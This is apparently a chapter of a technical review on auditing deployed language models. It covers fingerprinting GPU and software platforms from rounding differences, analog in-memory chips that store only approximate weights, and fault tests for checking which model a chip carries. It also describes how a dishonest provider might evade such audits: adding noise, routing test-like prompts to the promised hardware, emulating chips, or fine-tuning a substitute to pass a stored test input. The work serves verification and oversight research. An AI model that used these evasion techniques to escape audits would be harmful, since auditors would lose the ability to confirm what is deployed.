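In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) fill one 100 × 100 matrix with 0.02 and another with 0.005, then multiply the matching entries and add the 10,000 products. The exact total is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 gives 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905. Anyone who knows the calculation and the software can therefore tell which of the two chips ran it.

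### Equivalence classes

A platform is a chip together with its software. Platforms that give identical results for a given model and input form an equivalence class. Numerical outputs can at best reveal the class, so they identify a single platform only if it is the only one in its class.

The classes also depend on the model. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, ran three image classifiers on nine computers with ordinary processors. With the smallest classifier, the computers fell into four classes, and an AMD processor gave the same results as three Intel ones. With each of the two larger classifiers, the computers fell into six classes, and the AMD processor was alone in its class.

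Two rented machines, one from Google and one from Amazon, were both listed as Intel Broadwell but gave different results with the larger classifiers. Cloud companies guaranteed only a minimum processor generation, so Amazon may have supplied a newer chip.

One platform can also produce results from several classes. In their later study of 75 platforms, Schlögl and colleagues found that no two GPU platforms gave the same output vector. However, the P100 card produced four different results, and a verifier would need all four on record to recognise it.

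### Border inputs

Differences in the seventh decimal place disappear when a service returns only a label. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme solved this with boundary samples, images altered so that two labels are almost tied and the rounding decides between them. They describe an improved way to find such images in *iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021). The search starts with an ordinary image x and repeatedly changes its pixels:

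x_new = x_old + c · δ · α · sign(∇m(x_old)).

The gradient ∇m describes how the model's output responds to each pixel, α is a fixed step size, and δ is the gap between the model's confidence in its top two labels. The sign c is −1 while the label is correct and +1 once it is wrong, so the search reverses direction whenever it crosses the boundary, and its steps shrink as the gap does. When the gap is below about one in a million, the search also queries the other platforms, and it stops when exactly one type of processor gives a different label.

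In one example, two older Intel generations labelled a picture of clothing "coat" with 49.99996% confidence, while the other processors labelled it "shirt" with 50.00004% to 50.00011% confidence. The search succeeded for 70.5% of 400 clothing pictures, but for 28.25% of 400 pictures from a more varied set.

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, extended the idea to GPUs and called these images border inputs. Suppose platforms H and H′ give an image X the labels y and y′. Their search changes the image to maximise

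L = CE(F_H(X), y′) + CE(F_H′(X), y),

where F_H(X) are the logits on platform H, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is high for unlikely labels. While the platforms agree, this pushes both away from their shared label and towards the boundary. Once they disagree, it pushes each one further from the other's label.

For image classifiers on a single GPU, border inputs always distinguished one number format from another. They distinguished an RTX 8000 from an A100 in five of seven formats.

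Using gradients to search for border inputs worked badly for language models. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, so every step of the search had to jump from one token to another, which made it unstable. The search also had to keep the model's activations in memory to calculate gradients, which ruled out larger models. The nearly tied prompts that Chauvin and colleagues use are also border inputs, but finding them doesn't require gradients.

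### Classifying the bits of log-probabilities

The other method that Zhang and colleagues propose needs log-probabilities but no specially optimised inputs. The verifier trains a classifier on outputs from every platform it wants to recognise:

1. On each platform, it sends the model 256 requests to continue a list of random words. These prompts tend to keep the leading candidates for the next word close together.
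2. It records the log-probabilities of up to 256 candidates for each token and splits every number into its sign, exponent and fraction, each stored as an integer. For example, −1.75 in a 32-bit format becomes 1, 127 and 6,291,456. A change in the last bit changes the third integer by one.
3. It combines the numbers from four replies into one training example and labels it with the platform.
4. It trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between labelled groups.

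The verifier then sends similar requests to the provider and classifies the replies. Collecting the training data takes about 60,000 tokens per platform, which would cost at most $3 at the prices Zhang and colleagues cite. A bigger obstacle is that no service in Cai and colleagues' survey returned more than 20 log-probabilities per token.

When the verifier had access to the model, the classifier was right 83.9% to 100% of the time. The perfect scores came from simple comparisons, such as an A100 against an A6000. The 83.9% came from a test with 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three attention programs, where guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. In that test, the classifier identified BF16 combinations every time, but FP16 combinations only 64–74% of the time. FP16 is a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, so rounding probably leaves smaller differences between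 platforms. FP16 was less of a problem in a test with the serving program SGLang, where average accuracy over 16 combinations was 99.1%.

A verifier with access to the model can run it on each candidate platform. Without access, the verifier has to train the classifier on other models and hope the patterns carry over. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy up to three times that of guessing in this setting. For language models, the best result was 60.3% with four options, or 2.4 times chance, and the worst was 22.7%, slightly below chance. These tests compared only number formats, so they are not evidence that anyone can recognise the GPU running an unknown model.

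### Identifying the platform from text

Wimbauer and colleagues identify platforms without using log-probabilities. They ran three small language models on 30 combinations of four serving programs, six attention programs and three GPU types (the H100, A100 and L4). They prompted the models to recall a rare string of characters, answer a yes-or-no question, find a number in a long text, or repeat a sentence 100 times. These tasks exercise different parts of the serving software. For instance, a one-word answer depends almost entirely on how the server processes the prompt.

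One of the questions was whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. Qwen2.5-7B gave "Yes" a probability of 37.75% on a system with an A100, and 49.99% and 56.22% on two H100 systems with different serving programs. By the sampling formula, the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" was about −0.5, 0 and 0.25 respectively. This gap shifted between systems by much more than the typical 0.06 that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types, partly because the software differed too.

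The researchers scored each reply between 0 and 1 and trained separate classifiers for the serving program, attention program and GPU type. The table shows how often the GPU classifier was right, averaged over the three models. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Sampling temperature | GPU type identified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 58% |
| Above 0 and different from training | 34–42% |

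At temperature zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify all three components. But the classifier had been trained on the same systems' answers to the same prompts under the same batching conditions, so it only had to match known patterns. With a batch size that was not in its training data, it identified the GPU type 97%, 85% or 68% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are more realistic for an audit, since a customer can't control the provider's batch size.

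### What a fingerprint adds to an audit

In the earlier example with invented batch scores, the verifier had to raise its threshold from 1.23 to 1.53 to accept A100s as well as H200s. If a hardware fingerprint identifies the provider's chip as an H200, the verifier can go back to 1.23 and catch most quantised batches again.

Mistaking an A100 for an H200 would cause many false positives, though. Honest A100 scores averaged 1.3 in that example, so about 76% of honest batches from an A100 would fail the H200 threshold. If the verifier mistook one A100 in ten for an H200, the false positive rate for honest A100 users would rise from 1% to about 8.5%. A fingerprint that is right 90% of the time is therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for setting a threshold.

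A fingerprint can also expose a false claim about the hardware, for example if customers who pay for H100s discover that their requests ran on an A100. A dishonest provider might try to avoid this by sending anything that looks like a test to the promised chip, so Schlögl and colleagues wanted their altered images to look natural. Repeated requests for random words would be much easier to spot as tests.

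A fingerprint does not identify the weights. Even a correct identification of the chip is no evidence about the model, because a provider can run a cheaper model on the hardware it promised. All these classifiers also assign outputs to one of a list of known platforms, even if the provider has fine-tuned the model and the outputs match none of them.

The verifier therefore has to test the platform and the weights together. It can run the evaluated model on each accepted platform and check whether any of them reproduces the provider's results. An exact match in activations or log-probabilities supports the claims about both the platform and the weights. If the match is only approximate, a quantised model on one chip could look like the original model on another.

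### Chip types and individual cards

Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish an RTX 8000, a workstation card, from an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card. Border inputs failed in all seven number formats, and the bit classifier failed too. Both cards have the same compute capability, NVIDIA's version number for a chip's features, and a similar number of tensor cores. The two cards' results fell into the same equivalence class, so collecting more results would not have helped.

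Rounding can't distinguish individual cards of the same type, for the same reason. The cards have slight manufacturing differences, but digital circuits turn every signal into a 0 or a 1, so these differences don't normally affect the result, as Cankaya's matching A100s showed. A rounding fingerprint therefore can't reveal that a provider has moved a model to another A100, perhaps in another country. Identifying a single card requires a physical property such as timing, which Tee and Happel (2026) used to tell 24 H200s apart in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

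### Software updates, noise and imitation

A software update can change an honest provider's fingerprint, so the verifier should collect new reference data after each update. Some updates have no effect. For example, Zhang and colleagues found no difference between the CUDA versions they tried with one image classifier. If the fingerprint changes when the provider has reported no update, the verifier has reason to ask why.

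Maintaining reference systems is feasible when the provider uses public software. Wimbauer and colleagues consider it infeasible for outsiders to build them for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run their own software. An auditor would need the company's help.

A provider could also hide its platform by adding noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the returned values or slightly altering the inputs, but give no measurements of how well this works. Wimbauer and colleagues say the noise would have to change the answers to several yes-or-no questions that the model would otherwise answer consistently. They consider this acceptable for most everyday uses but perhaps not for medical ones. They think limits on the number and length of prompts would be easier to introduce, although a verifier could get around these by using several accounts.

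The verifier can average out noise if the provider generates it afresh for each request. If the noise in a log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 replies has a standard error of 0.01, small enough to reveal a shift of 0.06. The provider could prevent this by reusing the same noise whenever a prompt repeats. But noise also makes the provider's outputs differ more from the reference run, so a provider that wants to pass an audit has a reason not to add any.

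Rounding the returned log-probabilities to two decimal places would remove the small differences but leave a shift of 0.06 visible. Text contains even less numerical detail, yet it was enough to identify the GPU at temperature zero. Doing the whole computation in lower precision has less predictable effects. When Schlögl and colleagues switched an image classifier from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the number of classes among ordinary processors fell from nine to three, but AMD's Rome processors appeared in all three, depending on their number of cores.

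A provider could also imitate another chip with an emulator like Cankaya's, but emulation is slow, so response times might expose it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes timed matrix multiplications that distinguish a GPU's matrix units from slower emulation, but it describes these measurements as indicators of use, not proofs.

If a provider uses a genuine H100 only for audit prompts, the verifier can test answers to ordinary customer requests. Ordinary text contains fewer near-ties than specially chosen prompts, so the verifier needs more data. At the earlier estimate of about 0.3%, 10,000 tokens generated at temperature zero would include around 30 where two types of GPU produce different tokens.

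## What an analog chip holds in place of the evaluated weights

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a physical property of a memory cell. The chip can't set that property exactly, so it holds only an approximation of the evaluated weights, whereas two digital chips can hold exactly the same weights. The analog design is meant to save energy. Ordinary chips can spend more energy moving weights out of memory than multiplying them, so an analog chip does the multiplication inside the memory. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2024) cites a projection that such chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an NVIDIA A100.

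### How a crossbar multiplies

The memory cells sit where the rows and columns of a grid of wires cross, an arrangement called a crossbar array. The current through a cell is the voltage across it times its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. If the conductance represents a weight and the voltage represents an input, the current represents their product. The currents in each column add up in a single wire, and a converter at the end of the wire turns the total into a digital number.

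Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 1.0x₁ + 0.2x₂

y₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂

Suppose the chip represents a weight of 1 by 25 microsiemens (µS) and an input of 1 by 0.1 volts. The cells in the left column then need conductances of 25 and 5 µS, and those in the right column 10 and 20 µS. For inputs of 2 and 1, the rows get 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the columns carry

25 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 5.5 microamperes (µA)

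10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4.0 µA.

Each 2.5 µA stands for one unit of output, so the results are 2.2 and 1.6, which is correct.

If the cells instead end up at 24, 5.6, 10.7 and 19.2 µS, the currents become 5.36 and 4.06 µA, and the outputs 2.14 and 1.62. The chip has correctly multiplied the inputs by the wrong weights, 0.96, 0.224, 0.428 and 0.768.

A conductance can't be negative, so chips usually use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other. For example, a weight of −0.4 would need 0 µS in the positive cell and 10 µS in the negative one. Large matrices span many arrays, and digital circuits add up the arrays' partial results. Digital circuits also compute the matrix products inside attention, because both matrices change with every input.

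### Sources of error

Some memory cells have a limited number of usable levels. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) simulate cells with 20 or 100 levels in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*. Rounding weights to these levels is ordinary quantisation, and two chips of the same type would round each weight in the same way.

Programming noise is the error in writing a weight to a cell, and it differs from chip to chip. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, measured it on an IBM prototype. In phase-change memory, a pulse of current melts a tiny region of the cell, which cools into a form that conducts poorly, so a larger region lowers the conductance more. After each pulse, the researchers read the cell five times and sent another pulse if the average was more than 0.25 µS from the target, up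 to 55 times. About 25 seconds after programming, the conductances of cells with the same target still had a standard deviation of up to 1.2 µS, on a scale up to 25 µS. This is much more than the 0.25 µS tolerance, presumably because the cells kept changing after the last pulse.

Read noise comes from small fluctuations in conductance, so the same cell gives a slightly different current each time it is read. Averaging many readings removes the fast fluctuations, but much of the noise in phase-change memory is slow, so readings taken close together share most of their error. Temperature also changes the conductances, which Joshi and colleagues call a critical issue for all analog in-memory hardware.

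Some cells are stuck and barely respond to programming. In the IBM experiment, 0.9% of the cells with a target above zero never came within the tolerance, though some of these may not have been stuck. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes flash-memory chips that move weights from defective columns to spare ones and keep a table of the changes. Two of these chips may therefore store the same weight in different places.

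Finally, the converter rounds the total current. A 4-bit converter has 16 possible readings. If these are 0.5 µA apart, it returns 5.5 µA for both the correct current in the example above and the wrong one, 5.36 µA. Coarse rounding can hide small errors, but it usually adds larger ones. The converter also returns its lowest or highest reading for any current outside its range.

| Error | Same on all chips of a type? | When it changes |
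|---|---|---|
| Limited levels | Yes | Never |
| Programming noise | No | When the chip is reprogrammed |
| Stuck cells | No | Rarely |
| Read noise | No | On every run |
| Temperature effects | No | With the surroundings |
| Drift | No | Continuously, but more and more slowly |
| Converter rounding | Mostly | The rule stays the same, but noise can push a current across a rounding boundary |

### Drift

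Drift is the gradual change in conductance after programming. In phase-change memory, the conductance falls according to

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν),

where t is the time since programming, t₀ is the time of an earlier reading, and ν is the drift exponent. If ν is 0.05, a cell's conductance after a day is about 66% of what it was at 20 seconds. Every tenfold increase in age lowers it by the same 11%, so a cell loses as large a share between 20 and 200 seconds as between one day and ten days. Joshi and colleagues measured an average ν of about 0.06, which would leave 61% of the 25-second value after a day.

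The chip can correct for the average fall. It periodically applies a fixed voltage to the array, measures the total current, and divides it by the total measured just after programming. If the current has fallen to 66% of that first total, the chip divides the array's later outputs by 0.66.

This correction doesn't remove the differences between cells. Suppose two cells start at 10 µS, one with a ν of 0.04 and the other with a ν of 0.06. After a day they have fallen to about 7.2 and 6.1 µS. Dividing by 0.66 gives 10.8 and 9.2 µS, so the average is right again, but one weight is 8% too large and the other 8% too small. In real cells, ν also depends on the conductance the cell was programmed to, so large and small weights drift at different rates.

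Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated these errors for the image classifier ViT-B/16. For phase-change memory with a correction for average drift, their figures correspond to a typical error of 2.3% of the largest weight after one second and 3.0% after a day. For resistive memory, which stores a weight in a thin conducting path through an insulator, the error grew from 1.6% to 3.3%. Both memories then hold weights about as precisely as 4-bit quantisation, except that the errors are random and differ from chip to chip.

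### How much accuracy the models lose

Joshi and colleagues made the earliest of these measurements on ResNet-32, a small image classifier with 361,722 weights. They programmed each weight into a pair of phase-change cells, read the cells' conductances at intervals over a day, and ran the network in software with the measured values. The experiment therefore captured the errors in the cells but not the other errors of a complete analog computation.

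The model had been trained to tolerate noise, and 25 seconds after programming it was nearly as accurate as the digital version. Without drift correction, its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. The average conductance would have fallen only about 20% by then, but each layer passes a weaker signal to the next. In a simple chain of 32 layers, a 20% loss at each would leave less than a thousandth of the signal. With the global correction, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for the whole day.

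For language models, most of the evidence comes from simulations. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, found that unmodified language models on analog hardware don't even match the performance of 4-bit digital versions. Feng and colleagues ran two models with about eight billion parameters each, using 16 analog flash-memory chips for the linear layers and digital hardware for the rest. The table shows how accuracy changed in each case.

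| Model and test | Evidence | Digital | Analog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, images in 10 categories | Weights measured on a chip over a day, with drift correction | 93.9% | Above 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, images in 1,000 categories | Simulation, after a day | 84.5% | 37.4% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), four benchmarks | Simulation, after a day | 74.4% | 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, four benchmarks | Simulation, programming noise only | 82.1% | 76.5% |
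| Llama-3.2-1B, four benchmarks | Simulation, programming noise only | 50.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths | Linear layers on 16 flash chips | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| LLaDA-8B, school maths | Linear layers on 16 flash chips | 70.2% | 62.8% |

Karfakis and Gupta obtained the ViT-B/16 and Phi-4 results by simulating resistive memory with 6-bit converters. They quote the Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B results from Büchel and colleagues.

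Phi-4's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the smaller Phi-3-mini lost less than six points. The Phi-4 simulation also included a day of drift and coarse converters, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are more fragile. The assumed noise level also matters a great deal. When Karfakis and Gupta halved it in another simulation, ViT-B/16 came close to its digital accuracy without any changes to the model. An accuracy figure for analog hardware is therefore of little use without the noise level, the converter precision and the age of the weights.

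The flash-memory results are more direct evidence, although they come from a single cluster. Feng and colleagues put the effective noise at 0.15, meaning a typical weight was off by about 15% of its size. They estimate that Llama-3-8B would lose 2% of its performance at an effective noise of only 0.03.

LLaDA-8B lost less because it generates text differently. Llama can't change a token once it has written it, so an early mistake affects the rest of the answer. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, so it can leave uncertain tokens until it has more context. With 512 rounds instead of 256, its loss shrank from 7.4 points to 2.9, but each answer took twice as long. Feng and colleagues tested in simulation whether the extra rounds helped by averaging out the noise. Drawing new errors for each round gave no consistent advantage over keeping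 the same ones, so averaging doesn't seem to be the explanation.

### Changing the model to suit the chip

Developers can make a model more tolerant of these errors by adding random noise to its weights during training. At each step, the training program calculates the model's output with noisy weights, then uses the result to update the original weights. Joshi and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 3.8% of the largest weight in each layer, matching the level they had measured on the chip. In simulations of a larger image classifier with 21.8 million weights, this raised accuracy by about six points compared with ordinary training.

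Büchel and colleagues retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B on billions of tokens with noise of this kind. Phi-3-mini's average score rose from 76.5% to 79.7%, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 38.5% to 45.5%, even though the tests after retraining also included rounding by the converters.

Noise-aware training produces a new weight file, so a safety evaluation of the original file does not directly apply to it. The simplest solution is to evaluate the retrained file. According to *Analog Foundation Models*, the retrained models also work well when quantised for low-precision digital chips, so a developer could release the same file for both kinds of hardware and evaluate it once in digital form. That evaluation would not account for the errors of any particular analog chip.

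A few large weights set the scale for the whole array, which leaves the small ones with conductances barely larger than the noise. Karfakis and Gupta address this without retraining by multiplying the weight matrix by other matrices that spread out large values before storing it. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns a pair of weights of 0.8 and 0 into 0.57 and 0.57. Digital circuits apply matching rotations to the inputs and outputs, so without noise the layer would give exactly the same results as with the original weights. In the simulations from the table, the method raised Phi-4's average score to 72.2% and ViT-B/16's accuracy to 82.9%, each within about two points of the digital result.

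With this method, the numbers written to the chip look nothing like the evaluated file, even though the provider hasn't changed the model. A verifier that could read the cells would need to know the rotation to compare them with the file. Li and colleagues use a similar method for part of the model, multiplying some columns of weights by a constant and dividing the matching inputs by the same constant.

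They also train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to make up for the errors. In a simulation of Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the model's score on factual questions from about 7% to as much as 24%. Some of this gain probably came from learning the task, since the adapter was trained on similar questions. An adapter can therefore change the model's behaviour as well as repair it, so the evaluation has to include it. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in memory computing using low rank adapters* (Imai, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps the analog weights fixed and the adapters outside the array. If the adapters are stored digitally, a verifier can at least compare those files exactly.

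### Photonic chips and other analog hardware

Photonic processors calculate with light instead of current. For example, the brightness of a beam can represent an input, and the share of light a component lets through can represent a weight. A detector then adds up the light from several beams. Detector noise and temperature changes cause errors here too. If the processor loads its weights from digital memory, a verifier could check that copy exactly, but the optical components would still reproduce the weights imperfectly.

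The same is true of some electronic designs. SRAM, the fast digital memory inside most processors, stores exact bits, and a chip can keep its weights there while doing the multiplication in analog form. Such a chip can hold exactly the evaluated weights if the evaluators tested the same quantised version, but its results may still vary.

The analog hardware that has run language models so far is mainly prototypes. Feng and colleagues warn that their experiment doesn't show a complete model running on the analog chips. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a small language model, on an analog chip. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023) describes a speech model whose 45 million weights took up more than 140 million phase-change cells on five chips. Those chips lacked the digital circuits a product would need. None of these works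 describes a commercial analog product that serves a language model.

### Restating the claim

On chips that store weights as conductances, "the deployed weights equal the evaluated weights" is never true, even if the provider is completely honest. If two chips receive the same file, each ends up with its own set of errors. If the provider rewrites the weights to undo drift, the same chip gets a new set. The most that the provider can claim is that each weight satisfies

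deployed weight at time t = target weight + error at time t,

where the target comes from a specified file and the errors follow a stated distribution, called the error model. For this claim to be testable, the provider would have to specify:

- The target file, including any retraining, and the transformation used to write it to the chip.
- The size and distribution of the errors, and how they depend on the weight, the age of the cells and the temperature.
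- The precision of the converters, and which parts of the model run digitally.
- How the chip corrects for drift, and how long the provider waits before rewriting the weights.

The drift correction belongs on this list because it can change the model's digital settings. The global correction was not enough to keep ResNet-32's accuracy above 93.5% for a day, so Joshi and colleagues ran 2,600 training images through the network and recalculated the averages it uses to rescale its activations. A provider that used different images would end up with a slightly different model.

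Evaluators can then test the target file with many simulated sets of errors, each standing for one chip, since a single set isn't enough. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations of ResNet-18 on resistive memory, the unmodified model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three sets, so two chips with the same file would typically differ by almost four points. With their rotations, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of chips meet a safety limit, evaluators would need to draw 59 sets of errors at random and find that the model meets the limit with all of them, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

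The result depends on how accurate the error model is. Joshi and colleagues could reproduce the measured changes in accuracy only with a detailed model of how noise and drift depend on time and conductance. An error model with too little noise would make the chips look safer than they are. One with too much would let an honest provider's chips pass easily but could let deliberate changes to the weights pass too.

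The alternative is to repeat the safety evaluation on the chip that will serve customers. This tests the model with all of that chip's errors, including any that nobody has modelled, but the result applies only to that chip and only until the provider rewrites the weights. Drift can make it out of date sooner. For a large fleet, it would be more practical to evaluate many simulated chips and then run shorter tests on each real one. The shorter tests should include safety behaviour, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The experiments above measured accuracy on images, maths and general knowledge, so they don't show whether analog errors weaken refusals more or less than they weaken other abilities.

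## Testing whether an analog chip still carries the evaluated model

Engineers already test analog chips for memory cells that are broken or have drifted too far by running a few chosen inputs through the chip and checking whether the outputs have changed. Replacing the model would also change the outputs, so a verifier might hope to use the same tests on a provider's chips.

### Fault tests with one input or many

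The shortest of these tests uses a single image. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, start with random noise or a stock photo and adjust its pixels until a healthy classifier's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most of their classifiers have 1,000 outputs, one for each category, so one image is enough to calculate both figures. If the outputs on the chip have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard normal distribution is

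D = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2.

The test reports a fault if D reaches a threshold. If the mean moves to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.1, then D = −0.095 + 0.610 − 0.5, or about 0.015. Ahmed and Tahoori tried thresholds between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. Even at 10⁻⁴, a change of about 1% in the standard deviation is enough for the test to report a fault.

The simulations covered six image classifiers with up to 201 layers and two networks that label the individual pixels of an image, with 1,000 simulated chips for each type and level of fault. The test detected random noise in the weights every time, except in one setting where it detected 99.9% of cases. When between 0.02% and 0.1% of the stored bits were flipped, or that share of the weights was set to random levels, the test detected 98.6% to 100% of the faulty chips, slightly less than the consistent 100% claimed in the abstract. But even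 0.02% of the bits in ResNet-18, the smallest ResNet tested, is about 18,700 bits, so the results provide little evidence about whether the test would detect changes to a handful of weights.

*Few-Shot Testing* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024) uses a simpler score, the spread of the network's outputs. It optimises the input to make a healthy network's outputs as close together as possible, then flags a fault if they spread out too much. The paper reports that this detects all faults that reduce accuracy by 1–2%, but misses up to 5% of those that reduce it by 0.5% or less. When noise affected only a tenth of the layers, the detection rate for one small network fell to 88.8%. A provider that alters only a few layers might therefore be harder to catch.

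Older tests use more inputs. The table shows the detection rates that Ahmed and Tahoori collected in 2023. They took the rates for the older tests from the original papers, so the comparison is only rough.

| Test | Number of inputs | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked images that the network learns in extra training | 10,000 | 99.27% |
| Images altered to provoke mistakes | 1,024 | 98% |
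| Images altered using the network's gradients | 10–50 | 76–84% |
| A compact set that requires the training data | 16–64 | 100% |
| One-shot test | 1 | 100% |

The watermark test changes the model's weights, so evaluators would have to test the retrained model. Another method continuously measures the power that the memory arrays draw, which depends on the conductances. The chip needs extra circuits for this, and Ahmed and Tahoori give no detection rate. The measured power is the sum over many cells, so a provider could probably raise some weights and lower others without changing it much.

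Some later tests measure how well the chip performs. *Adaptive Testing of Compute-in-Memory Based CNNs Using Probabilistic Test Acceptance Limits* describes a method that runs test images through a chip and updates a confidence interval for its accuracy as it goes. The test can stop once the result is clear, so very good and very bad chips need fewer images than borderline ones. It was 2.2 times as fast as earlier methods, or 4.6 times as fast when it used the most informative images first. A companion test for GPT-2 measures the model's average cross-entropy on text. It was 15 to 272 times as fast as running the full set of texts, and it passed no critically bad chips.

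*Structural Testing of a RRAM-based AI Accelerator Core* (Serlis, Xun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests based on a network's inputs and outputs rely on unrealistic fault models. It instead simulates the circuit with one broken connection or short circuit at a time, and looks for combinations of weights and inputs for which the fault changes the converter's reading. The test has to write a chosen value to each cell it examines, which would erase the model, so a verifier could use it before the provider loads the model but not while the chip is serving customers.

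### Why a fault test cannot identify the model

In the one-shot experiments, any variation in the weights counts as a fault. The test flagged every simulated chip with random noise of 1%, but the weights on Feng and colleagues' flash-memory chips were typically off by about 15%. With the same threshold, analog chips carrying the evaluated model would almost certainly fail. Ahmed and Tahoori don't report a false positive rate for chips with normal programming errors.

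A verifier could raise the threshold until honest chips pass, but might then miss most changes. In one of the 2024 experiments, raising the threshold from 0.14 to 0.17 above the healthy network's score reduced the detection rate from 100% to 17.1%. How much this matters for an audit depends on how far apart the scores of honest and altered chips are, which Ahmed and Tahoori didn't measure.

The one-shot score also uses only the mean and standard deviation of the outputs, which stay the same if two outputs trade places. If a provider swapped the final weights for "cat" and "dog", the chip would label cats as dogs and dogs as cats but get the same score. A verifier with a reference run could detect the swap by comparing each output with the same output in that run.

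None of the tested cases involved a different model, or one fine-tuned to pass. The chip stores the test image so that it can test itself, so a dishonest provider would have the image too. The provider could fine-tune the model on new data while training it to keep the expected response to that image. Random faults don't adapt to the test, so a high detection rate for faults is weak evidence that the test would catch a dishonest provider.

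Performance tests have a similar weakness because any model that performs well enough will pass. A different language model could pass the GPT-2 test if its cross-entropy were low enough. No published audit appears to have tested which language model an analog chip is running, so the detection rates for such an audit are unknown.

### How small a change could be visible

An idealised calculation gives a rough idea of what is possible. Suppose the verifier can read a million weights individually and has averaged away the read noise. Suppose also that the programming errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that the provider has loaded a substitute whose weights each differ from the evaluated ones by 0.1s.

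In Karfakis and Gupta's simulation of freshly programmed phase-change memory, s is 2.3% of the largest weight. At that value, a change of 0.1s is about as large as the rounding errors in an 8-bit copy that uses one scale for the whole layer.

If the verifier suspects a particular substitute, such as a published fine-tuned version, it knows which weights should be higher and which lower. It can subtract the evaluated weights from the measured ones, reverse the sign wherever the substitute's weight is lower, and add up the results. On an honest chip, the total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √1,000,000 × s, or 1,000s. With the substitute, the average total is 1,000,000 × 0.1s, or 100,000s. The substitute therefore stands out by

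√n × 0.1 = 100 standard deviations.

A verifier that doesn't know what the substitute looks like can only check whether the errors are larger than expected. The change raises the average squared error from s² to 1.01s². On an honest chip, the average of n squared errors has a standard deviation of √(2/n) × s², which is 0.14% of s² for a million weights. The change then stands out by

√(n/2) × 0.01 ≈ 7 standard deviations.

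This test works only if the verifier knows the variance of honest errors, s², to better than about 1%. Otherwise it can't distinguish a substitute model from the evaluated model running on a chip that is slightly noisier than expected.

Current error models may not be that precise. Feng and colleagues fitted one to their flash chips and compared its predictions with the measured errors in the chips' matrix products. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.003, compared with 0.246 for a normal distribution not fitted to the chips. By the one-shot formula, a divergence of 0.003 could mean the predicted standard deviation is off by about 5.5%, and the variance by 11%. Reading more weights would not remove this uncertainty. An unknown change to the weights would have to be about 0.33s per weight to raise the variance by the same 11%.

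The calculation also assumes that the substitute changes every weight. If it changes only 1,000 of the million, a known change stands out by √1,000 × 0.1, or about 3 standard deviations, but an unknown change raises the average squared error by only 0.001%, far too little to detect.

### Correlated errors, drift and limited access

Real chips don't satisfy these assumptions. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses an error model in which the size of the programming error depends on the weight and on the largest weight in its column. A verifier who knows this relationship can account for it by giving less importance to the noisier cells.

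Errors that many cells share are a bigger problem. Karfakis and Gupta point out that an imperfect reference current can cause the same error in many columns. Le Gallo and colleagues list voltage drops along the wires, which depend on how much current the other cells draw. Suppose 1% of each cell's error variance comes from an error shared by all cells, and a known substitute raises every weight by 0.1s. The shared error has a standard deviation of 0.1s, which doesn't shrink when the verifier adds more cells. The substitute's shift is then about 1 standard deviation instead of 100. A substitute that raises half the weights and lowers the other half would be much easier to detect, because the shared error would cancel.

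Correlation between errors also weakens the search for an unknown change. If each group of 100 weights shared one error, a million weights would contain only 10,000 independent errors, and the result would fall from 7 standard deviations to 0.7.

Drift makes the expected variance harder to predict. In the phase-change simulation, this variance rose by about 70% within a day. The verifier would have to predict this growth almost perfectly to notice an unknown change of 0.1s.

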